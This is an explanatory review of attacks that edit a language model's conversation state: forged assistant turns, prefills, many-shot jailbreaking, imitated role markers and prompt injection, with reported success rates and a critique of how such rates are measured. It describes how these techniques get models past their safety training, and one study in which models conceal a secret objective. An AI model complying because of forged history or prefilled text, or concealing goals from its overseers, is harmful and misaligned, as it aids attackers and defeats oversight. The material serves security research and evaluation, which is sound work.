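# Adversaries who can edit a model's conversation state: threat models, realism and the validity of tests

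## What is conversation state, and who stores it?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding it to the text so far. A model's conversation state is everything it receives before it writes its next token: the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the chat, tool results, notes retrieved from memory and, on some systems, a saved record of earlier reasoning. Between turns, this state is stored as ordinary data on somebody's computer, and whoever controls it there may be able to shorten, rewrite or add to it.

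Red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does) often edit the conversation state themselves. They delete a refusal and ask again, or insert an earlier answer that the model never wrote. Whether a real attacker can do the same depends largely on where the product stores its transcript.

### From a list of messages to one sequence

A developer's program sends a chat model a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing instructions), user, and assistant (the model's own replies). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains that a template flattens this list into a single sequence of tokens and inserts control tokens, or role markers, that show where each message begins or ends and who is speaking. On many models, the last role marker opens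 the assistant's reply, and without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One marks the start and end of each user message, and the other labels the speaker of every message. A model performs drastically worse when it receives the wrong markers.

Tools add two more kinds of entry, the request and the result. When a model uses a web search tool that the developer runs, the model writes a structured request, and the developer's program runs the search and adds the result to the sequence. The model has no independent way to check that the tool returned that text. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes the company's current format, in which the request and the result are separate items with a shared identifier.

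The same holds for everything else in the sequence. A model's learned parameters stay fixed during a chat, so they hold no record of the exchange. Providers cache intermediate computations to save time, but the cache is derived from the same tokens and adds no information. The model therefore has no separate record to show whether a message was deleted from the sequence, or whether it wrote a message that appears there under the assistant's marker.

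The effect of the markers themselves is less clear. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a false calculation (5 × 16 = 96) identical to the byte and changed only its role label, and this alone affected whether models explicitly flagged the error. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined the internal states of models with four architectures and found that the style of a passage determined which role the model assigned to it, while the tags gave no reliable boundary. The first result concerns what models write and the second what they represent internally, so a label can change behaviour without reliably separating one speaker's text from another's.

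### Three turns, stored in two places

In OpenAI's example of multi-turn chat, a user asks for the capital of France and then for its population. Suppose the model answers "Paris" and then "about two million", and the user next asks, "Is that more than Madrid's?" The model can answer only if it can see the earlier turns, because "that" refers to the number in the previous answer.

**Client-held history.** The caller, the program that sends requests to the model, keeps the transcript and sends all of it every time. The first request contains the developer's instructions and the first question. The second adds the model's answer, "Paris", and the second question. The third contains the instructions, three questions and two answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", meaning that the service needs no record of the previous one.

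So before the second request the caller can change "Paris" to "Lyon", and before the third it can change or leave out any of the earlier messages. This is a documented feature. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer types the assistant's line, "Who's there?", by hand. Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude, *Using the Messages API*, states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude." Developers have good reasons to do this, such as supplying a sample dialogue or trimming a long chat. Preserved reasoning is harder to edit because providers often encrypt or sign it.

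With **server-held history**, the provider or the application stores the transcript and accepts only the new message from the caller. In OpenAI's version, the first response includes an identifier. The second request contains only "And its population?" and that identifier, and the third contains only the Madrid question and the identifier of the second response. The caller never sends "Paris" back, so it has no chance to alter it. The model still processes the full text each time, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

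The caller can still change the context the model receives, because it chooses which response identifier to send. If the third request uses the first response's identifier instead of the second's, the population exchange is left out and the conversation branches from "Paris". OpenAI documents such forks as a normal use. The caller can also supply different top-level instructions at every turn, since these don't carry over from one response to the next.

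OpenAI also offers a longer-lived conversation object, which gives developers still more control. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a developer can start one with up to 20 items, including assistant messages, which are "presumed to have been generated by the model". OpenAI's *Items* lists operations to create, delete, list and retrieve items in a stored conversation, but none to update them. A developer therefore can't overwrite "Paris" in place, but can delete it or start a new conversation in which the answer was "Lyon".

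Storage on the provider's side therefore does little to stop a developer who holds the API key, the secret credential that lets a program call the model. It restricts the end user of an application, who has a text box and no key. If the application keeps the history on its own server and passes on only what the user types, the conversation is append-only for that user, who can add new messages but not change old ones. If the application instead keeps the history in the user's browser and trusts whatever the browser sends back, the user can change old messages, even if the developer never meant to allow it.

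Providers also seem to have built stored history mainly for convenience. Anthropic released a version called message threads in beta in November 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) present it as a way to send smaller requests and receive the first token sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Resending the full history remains the default.

### What an agent adds

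An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results until it finishes a task. Its state fills up with text that neither the developer nor the user typed, such as retrieved memory. The application saves notes from earlier sessions, searches them when a new request arrives and pastes the relevant ones into the sequence. This makes the memory store a target for outsiders.

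Conversation state can also include summaries. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per request, and long tasks exceed it. Many systems then compact the conversation by replacing older turns with a shorter version. OpenAI offers compaction both as an automatic step on its servers and as a separate request. After compaction, the France exchange might survive only as a note that the user asked about Paris and its population. If the note gives the wrong figure, the model no longer has the original answer to check it against.

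Agent systems may also save checkpoints, points in a task from which work can resume. The data company Snowflake stores agent conversations as threads of numbered messages. According to its *Use threads with the Cortex Agent REST API*, the caller specifies which assistant message each new request follows. Naming the latest message continues the thread, while naming an earlier one forks it. Forking lets a developer recover from an agent's mistake, but it also lets an attacker try again from the same point in the conversation.

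### Five operations on the same transcript

The attacks in the following sections combine five operations. The table applies each of them to the France exchange.

| Operation | What the adversary does | What the model then has before it |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Abandons the chat and starts an empty one | The developer's instructions and a new first question |
| Rewind | Deletes the Madrid question and its answer, then asks something else | The first two exchanges, with no sign of a third |
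| Forge a turn | Changes the first answer to "Lyon", then asks for the population | A record in which the assistant itself named Lyon |
| Prefill | Starts the reply to the Madrid question with "Yes, by" | A reply already under way, which it must continue |
| Inject | Plants a false population figure on a page that the search tool fetches | The false figure inside a tool result |

A forged turn and a prefill both attribute text to the assistant that it didn't write, and people often confuse them. Anthropic defines a prefill as text in an assistant message that comes last in the list. At the token level, a forged turn is a complete message with more tokens after it. A prefill has no end-of-message marker, so the model continues from the adversary's last token. Some open models have a separate field for reasoning, and Hugging Face documents how to prefill that field instead of the visible answer.

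Reset needs the least access, since anyone who can open a new chat can do it. But an application with long-term memory may carry notes from the old chat into the new one, so the model doesn't start from nothing. The provider may also keep records that the model never receives. OpenAI, for example, stores responses for 30 days by default.

Injection differs from the other four in who can perform it. The person who edits the web page doesn't need an account with the service and may never see the conversation. They can add text but usually can't remove or replace any.

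### Threat models and success rates

A threat model describes an adversary's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define a threat model for jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Their definition includes a criterion for success, a distribution of goals from which the harmful requests come, and the conditions of the attack, which cover constraints, resources and information. The ability to edit a transcript is one of these conditions. An attacker who can only send messages and an attacker who can also rewrite the model's replies therefore fall under different threat models, even if both want the same phishing email, and a success rate measured for the second attacker does not estimate the success rate for the first.

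Attack success rate itself has two common meanings. It can be the share of single attempts that reach their goal, or the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt on a target succeeds independently with probability $p$, all k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of tries. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method picked the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, while the rival had only one response, after a long search for a good prompt, so the gap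 between 89% and 31% can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another team's study had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different automated judges of success, and many of the supposedly harmful requests in the shared set were innocuous, so neither figure is a good measure of how dangerous the model was. The comparison does suggest that many tries alone can account for most of a high success rate.

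Judge errors can distort the measured rate further. If a judge labels a fraction TPR of true successes and a fraction FPR of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true rate. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but one scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between them.

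Recent figures show how much more often prompt injection can succeed over repeated attempts than on a single one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic in which injection against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The rate for Anthropic's own Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic was evaluating a competitor in this comparison. For an older model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, in a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

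Both pairs fall short of the formula. A uniform 3.1% chance per attempt would give about 38% within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured figure. One likely reason is that targets differ. If ten targets each yield 20% of the time, practically all of them will have yielded within 49 attempts. If two always yield and eight never do, the single-attempt rate is also 20%, but further attempts don't raise the overall success rate. The attempts may also not have been independent. The formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same state, which an attacker can achieve by resetting or rewinding the conversation. An attacker who has to continue in the same chat makes the next attempt with the last refusal still in the transcript.

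## What happens when an attacker forges earlier turns?

An attacker who can edit the transcript can replace a refusal with an answer the model never gave, or invent a whole exchange in which the model had already agreed to help. In published tests, forged turns got most models to produce material that their developers had trained them to withhold. Several of those tests lack the controls needed to tell how much the forgery itself contributed.

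### One false offer

Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, describe a very simple version, the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker starts a conversation on a sensitive topic and writes both the user's question and the assistant's reply. In the forged reply, the assistant briefly discusses the topic, says that more is available, and asks whether the user wants the restricted material. The attacker then answers yes. The model receives a transcript in which it appears to have made an offer that the user accepted, and it often supplies the material.

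The attack works only if the client stores the conversation history or the attacker runs the model on their own hardware. The attacker doesn't need to search for a clever prompt and can send the whole invented exchange in a single request.

Russinovich and Salem, both of Microsoft, tried the attack on 11 tasks. These ranged from plainly dangerous ones, such as a recipe for ricin or a ransomware program, to mild ones, such as a fight scene and a foul-mouthed rant about inflation. They ran each task up to five times on each model, counted it as a success if any trial produced the material, and checked the outputs by hand. Llama 3.1 completed all 11 tasks in both sizes tested, as did Gemini 2 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 completed nine, o3-mini eight and o1 six, and none of the three produced the pipe-bomb instructions. Llama 2 completed none in either size, and the paper does not explain why.

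The paper has no direct-request baseline, so it can't show how many of these tasks the models would have completed if simply asked. This matters most for the mild tasks, since many chatbots will write a fight scene on request. Counting a task as a success if any of five trials succeeded also raises the rate, but probably not by much here, because Russinovich and Salem report that most tasks succeeded on the first trial.

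A baseline is easy to add. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) submits 150 cybersecurity requests once each to eight models with no earlier turns, then repeats them after two invented exchanges in which the assistant either accepted or refused. A smaller panel matches the accepted and refused answers for length and adds an invented history about an unrelated password reset. These controls help separate the effect of earlier acceptance from the effects of transcript length and topic.

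### When the attacker has only a text box

According to Microsoft's blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, Copilot and ChatGPT "are not susceptible" to the Context Compliance Attack because they keep the conversation on their own servers. This is true of the attack as described, because a person typing into ChatGPT can't submit a message with the assistant's role marker.

However, this protection depends on how each application handles its history. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined third-party chatbot plugins for websites and found that some accept the message history sent with a request without checking that it is genuine. An attacker can forge assistant messages in all of these vulnerable plugins, and in all but one can also forge system messages, which usually carry the developer's authority.

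Even an application that stores its own history must pass on what the user types. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) imitated past turns inside an ordinary user message, a method they call chat history tampering. Their attacker can send user messages but can't edit any earlier message, and knows nothing about the model's architecture or role markers. The provider may also block text that contains the real markers.

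The attacker therefore needs substitute markers that the model will treat as boundaries between turns. Wei and colleagues divided these markers into labels for the two speakers and three kinds of separator. They then searched for good combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, recombines the better ones and introduces variations. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, proposed the first candidates and the variations.

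To score a candidate, they started with a short real conversation, pasted in a different one formatted with the substitute markers, and asked the model to repeat its last message exactly. For an answer $a$ and an expected message $m$, the score is the share of the message's tokens that appear in the answer:

$$S(a,m)=\frac{|a\cap m|}{|m|}.$$

The forgery succeeded if the answer scored above 0.5 against the pasted message and below 0.5 against the real one. The best set of markers succeeded in 98% of cases on GPT-3.5, 92% on Llama 3 8B and 82% on InternLM 7B. These figures exclude conversations where the model failed the task even with its genuine markers.

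Getting a model to repeat a forged message is easier than getting it to produce harmful material. To elicit harmful material, Wei and colleagues added invented turns in which the assistant had agreed to help, and combined them with existing attacks. One attack tells the model to ignore its instructions, and another replaces sensitive words with placeholders. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

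| Model | Override order alone | Override order with forged agreement | Word substitution alone | Word substitution with forged agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 68% | 93% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 66% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 2% | 62% | 75% |
| InternLM 7B | 1% | 83% | 95% | 98% |

The paper's headline rate, up to 97% on ChatGPT, includes the effect of word substitution, which alone accounted for most of the successes on these five models. The forged agreement added 3 to 25 percentage points. Combined with the override order, it raised the rate sharply on Vicuna and InternLM but not on Gemma or the two Llama models. Llama 2's resistance to the Context Compliance Attack looks less like general robustness, since word substitution alone got past the 13B model 68% of the time.

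These rates are somewhat too high as a measure of harm, because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. When they had GPT-4 judge whether the replies were harmful, the rates were up to 15 points lower. They also simulated the web chat through the API, using only the text of one user message, so they didn't test the ChatGPT website itself or any filters it had.

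The combined attack on GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's genuine markers failed in 39% of attempts, mostly because the API detected the markers and rejected the request. With the substitute markers found by search, about 98% of attempts succeeded. These results are compatible with Microsoft's statement, because server-held history stops a user from adding a real assistant turn but not from pasting in an imitation. How well the imitation works depends on the model and the filter.

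### Imitated markers on newer models

The models in that 2024 study are several generations old. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested marker imitation on much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. They put the forged text in a tool result and mostly impersonated the user, whereas Wei and colleagues put theirs in a user message and impersonated the assistant. The underlying weakness is similar, because in both cases the model has to distinguish real message boundaries from imitated ones.

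In principle, a model can easily tell a genuine turn marker from a typed imitation. A genuine marker is usually a reserved token that only the chat template can produce. If someone types the same characters, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens. A model could identify the speaker by looking back to the last reserved token and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues argue that a network of only two layers could do this.

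Edelman and colleagues first used the workplace tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing injection attacks on agents. Since a model may refuse a malicious task no matter who asks, they also measured how often it obeyed when the request came from the real user. The last column divides the rate at which the model obeyed injected requests by that control rate.

| Model | Forged user asks, in a tool result | Real user asks | Forged rate as a share of real rate |
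|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63% |

So a forged user had almost the same authority as the real one on four of the six models. Without the control, the 29.7% for Claude Opus 5 would look like fairly good resistance. In a second test, the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool of ordinary errands, such as forwarding an email. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

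Edelman and colleagues gave their attacker more freedom than a real one might have. The attacker could insert any text into the tool result, and nothing removed or altered suspicious characters. A tool that cleans its output could block some of these forgeries. Even so, the results contrast sharply with the 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts that Anthropic reported for injection against Opus 5. Differences between the tests may explain the gap, but resistance to common injections may also carry over poorly to imitated markers.

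### Hundreds of invented exchanges

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a large number of invented exchanges. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests for violent or deceitful content, but 256 worked consistently. The harmful response rate had not levelled off at about 70,000 tokens.

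They described the trend with a power law. For $n$ invented exchanges,

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n)] = Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left-hand side is the average negative log-probability of a particular harmful response, so a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples help, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches as $n$ grows. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

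Anil and colleagues tried to defend against the attack with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training on examples of the attack itself. Both methods raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ largely unchanged. If, for illustration, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is zero, then after training doubles $C$ the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but a longer window has room for the extra examples.

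*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) strengthened the attack by adding affirmations and negative examples to the invented dialogue and choosing its topics to suit the request.

Adding turns doesn't make every kind of forgery more effective. *ChatInject* (2025) put imitated chat templates into text that an agent reads, with invented dialogues meant to persuade the agent to carry out the attacker's task. The success rate stayed fairly stable regardless of the number of turns. Lengthening an argument for one action apparently doesn't help the attacker the way adding more examples does.

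Accounts of many-shot jailbreaking also don't always distinguish separate turns from pasted text. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language summary, describes a faux dialogue "within a single prompt". Anil and colleagues also sent the dialogue as a single query, but they note that the plain form of the attack needs API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai don't let users insert invented histories. When the client holds the history, a caller can send hundreds of separate messages, and the template gives each one a genuine marker. If a user pastes the same words into a text box, the model receives them all inside one user message.

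In their formatting tests, which used prompts designed to make Claude 2.0 insult people, they swapped the user and assistant labels, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", or translated the dialogue. These changes shifted the starting level of the curve but had little effect on its slope, and they seemed to make the attack more effective. Correct role markers may therefore not be essential to many-shot attacks. The Context Compliance Attack probably depends on them more, since a single turn has to pass as the assistant's own.

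### Why models go along with forged turns

A model has no separate record of what it wrote, so an attacker can forge its earlier turns. This doesn't explain why a model trained to refuse harmful requests would continue a harmful conversation. Researchers have proposed several reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

One explanation is a gap in training. *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) argues that the assistant messages in training data are by definition correct and safe, so models never learn to doubt anything under the assistant's label. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result. It is at least consistent with the earlier finding that a role label alone can change whether a model flags a false calculation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a separate question, whether models can disown forged text, by asking them directly.

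In-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, has better support as an explanation for many-shot attacks. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. The attack also worked with swapped speaker labels, which is expected if the pattern matters more than who supposedly set it. Even short histories can have an effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted two turns in which the assistant agreed with stereotypes, Vicuna's average rate of agreement rose from 7% to 69%. But in-context learning explains the Context Compliance Attack less well. One forged offer, with no full answer in it, was enough for most of the models that Russinovich and Salem tested, although five harmful answers had failed to sway Claude 2.0 a year earlier.

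If models continue patterns, refusals in the history should make further refusals more likely. *GRAF* (2025) makes this claim, illustrates it with examples, and removes safety warnings from the model's earlier answers before continuing an attack. Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful exchanges, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the same prompt cut the rate to 2%. Refusals seem to have little effect when harmful answers heavily outnumber them, but this doesn't show how much a single refusal matters in a short chat.

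Another possible reason is where the harmful request appears. Microsoft suggests that safety training for many systems focuses on the user's latest message, and that these systems accept the history with little scrutiny. In the Context Compliance Attack, the user's last message is only a "yes", and the forged assistant turn describes the restricted material on offer. Russinovich and Salem didn't test this explanation separately, for example by moving the same offer into the user's words.

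Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence that apparent authorship matters. They compared their forged history with a role-play attack that used the same speaker names and messages but openly asked the model to continue a dialogue. Presenting the dialogue as real history raised the attack's success rate from 53% to 73% on Vicuna 7B and from 39% to 91% on ChatGLM2 6B, but lowered it from 82% to 73% on InternLM.

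*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* provides a cleaner test, using forged reasoning instead of a forged answer. The attacker writes a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that the model may comply, then adds it to a harmful user message. Across six OpenAI models, this succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the requests alone. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded far more to the passages' style than to their arguments.

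Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool. Some conversations used misleading content, and others used imitated markers around random web text. Imitated markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than markers alone did.

Training a model to resist one kind of forgery may make it vulnerable to the other. Edelman and colleagues found that training a small two-layer network against misleading content made it attend to markers instead, but it did not learn to tell real markers from fake ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which had been fooled by both kinds of forgery. Training against misleading content helped it resist new examples of that kind, but imitations of Qwen's own markers still fooled it. It did not get better at resisting misleading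 content when trained against imitated markers.

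## What happens when an attacker writes the start of the reply?

With a prefill, the attacker writes the first word of the model's reply and sometimes the next several hundred. This differs from a forged turn, which ends before the reply begins, so the model still generates the first word itself. Prefills have worked on nearly every openly downloadable model that researchers have tried. Several defences stop the standard versions of the attack, but mostly when someone other than the attacker is running the model.

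### Fixing the first tokens

A model $M$ normally samples each token $y_t$ of its reply from a distribution that depends on the request $x$ and on the reply so far, written $P_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill attack as one that skips the first $k$ of these draws. The attacker supplies the tokens $\hat y_{1:k}$, and the model samples only what comes after them:

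$$y_{k+1}\sim P_M(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{1:k}).$$

The request and the model's parameters stay the same.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with an agreeing phrase 2% of the time. Suppose also that, once the agreeing phrase is in place, the model backs out only 10% of the time. The chance of a harmful reply is then

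$$P(\text{agrees}\mid x)\times P(\text{no later refusal}\mid x,\text{agrees})=0.02\times 0.9=0.018.$$

A prefill sets the first factor to 1 by removing the step at which the model usually refuses, which raises the chance of a harmful reply from 1.8% to 90%. An attacker without a prefill could reach the same 90% chance of at least one harmful reply by sending the request 127 times. A fair test of prefilling therefore has to give the control many tries.

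### Is safety training only a few tokens deep?

Qi and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation for why prefill attacks work, which is that safety alignment is shallow. They argue that whether a model refuses depends on the first few tokens of its reply, so an attack that gets past those tokens succeeds. The toy model is shallow in this sense because almost all of its safety comes from the first draw.

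Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked inside small open models to see where refusal fails. A three-word agreeing prefix cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. The prefix had a smaller effect on larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% at 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% at 14 billion.

The models answered harmful requests even though their internal states contained a strong signal of harm. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. Requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack scored 0.975 on average, against 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon points out that the prefix could not have changed this score, because a model processes tokens in order and the prefix comes after the prompt.

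Kwon then added the internal signal for harm back into the model at different points in the reply. Adding it over the prefix and roughly the first seven generated tokens restored refusal for 42% of requests, about as many as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal for only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single opening position restored it for 9%. This supports the shallow account but widens the vulnerable region from the first token or two to an early stretch of the reply.

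Kwon also tested why the model continues from the prefix by blocking the early part of the reply from attending to it, so that the model could no longer draw on those tokens directly. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when an equal amount of attention to other tokens was blocked. In a base model, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, and the matched control had no effect. Since the base model had no safety training to suppress, the prefix seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text. Safety training still had some effect, because the chat model was more likely than the base model to turn to refusal words once attention to the prefix was blocked.

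These results come from one independent author, and most of the detailed experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The restored refusals did not replicate cleanly on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, although harmful content still dropped. How far the account applies to the largest models is unknown.

The length of the prefix matters as well. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) found that a short prefix succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests, depending on the model and the benchmark, and a 500-token one on 83% to 94%. They also tracked internal signals for refusal and for harmfulness as three small chat models read through a prefix. Both signals weakened, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefix it had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. After the prefix ended, the refusal signal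 recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

### The current reply and the previous turn

If refusal is strongest at the start of a reply, a forged earlier turn should be less effective than a prefill, because the model still writes the start of its next reply itself. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, compared the two while studying whether models confess to hidden goals. They gave a model a secret objective in its system instructions, such as booking only one airline's flights whatever the price, and told it to keep the objective confidential. They questioned the model after it finished its task.

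For the forged turn, they inserted an earlier answer in which the model admitted to having a secret objective, then asked the model to complete a sentence stating that objective. For the prefill, they put both the admission and the start of that sentence into the current reply. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations.

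| Model | Neither | Forged earlier turn | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | up to 40% of details | up to 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | not possible through OpenAI's API |

The order of the results on Claude matches what the shallow account predicts. GPT-4.1 revealed nothing after the forged admission, so putting words into an earlier turn does not reliably commit a model to them. In the Context Compliance Attack, by contrast, one forged offer was enough to make most models comply. But Li and colleagues measured whether a model reveals a secret, and a model that keeps a secret under pressure might still answer a harmful request.

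A prefill also controls content less than the 100% suggests. When Li and colleagues gave Claude an innocent decoy objective to offer under questioning, the share of true details fell by 40 to 48 points on three of the four tasks, and Claude mentioned the decoy in nearly every interrogation. The prefill made Claude say something about a secret objective, but the objective it gave was often the decoy.

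### Twenty-three kinds of prefix, fifty models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, ran the largest test of prefill attacks so far. They tested 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from six providers on 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined 23 families of prefix and prepared five variants of each, making 115 prefixes per request. An uncensored version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote most of them, so the attacker needs little skill in writing prompts.

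Two automated judges scored each response without seeing the prefix, and it counted as a success only if both rated it as strong help with the harmful request. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five variants of family $a$ works on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set of requests $R$, the study reports two success rates:

$$\text{best}=\max_a\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}S(r,a),\qquad \text{any}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_a S(r,a).$$

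The best rate applies to an attacker who uses one family for every request and happens to have picked the strongest, and even that attacker gets five attempts. The any rate applies to an attacker who tries all 115 prefixes on each request.

The control was an attacker who sent each request 115 times with no prefix. In the toy example above, this would produce at least one harmful reply 88% of the time. Some real models were almost as weak, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also often complied when asked repeatedly. For these models, a high success rate with prefixes is little evidence of the effect of prefilling. Clearer evidence comes from models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which resisted repeated direct requests well but complied more than 90% of the time with the best family of prefix.

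For four of six large recent models, the most effective family of prefixes succeeded on more than 90% of requests. The rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Trying every prefix raised the rate to nearly 100% for almost all the models and to 75% for the Qwen model. The Qwen model was therefore much less resistant to an attacker who could keep trying than to one who used a single family of prefixes.

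The families differed widely in strength, as their average success across the six models shows.

| Family of prefix | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitated system message or policy | 73.7% |
| Invented scholarly references on the topic | 67.5% |
| Opening of a sequence for the model to complete | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Generic agreement | 19.6% |

A prefix of generic agreement, the textbook form of the attack, did poorly on these models, even though a similar prefix had been highly effective on Kwon's smaller ones. The studies measured success differently, since Kwon counted refusal phrases and Struppek and colleagues required substantial help. But both suggest that the topic of the prefix matters more than its agreeable tone. In Kwon's tests, an equally cheerful opening that promised a poem produced no harmful instructions.

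Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the larger versions were more vulnerable.

All these rates depend on automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning. An attacker who collects 115 answers about a weapon still has to work out which, if any, are accurate.

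### Prefixes inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, which gives an attacker two places to put a prefix. Struppek and colleagues mainly put theirs at the start of the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the attacks they counted as successful typically produced harmful instructions in the reasoning and then a refusal in the final answer. Counting these as successes is reasonable if the attacker runs the model locally and can read all of its output, but a service that hides the reasoning would have shown its user only the refusal.

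Prefixes placed in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B succeeded on only 25% of requests, even when a success with any of the 115 prefixes counted, because the model usually wrote that the request broke the rules and then refused. When Struppek and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section and put the prefix in the final answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%.

Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. For almost all the families, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. Attackers who want factual information may not care, but the loss could be serious for a task that needs careful working.

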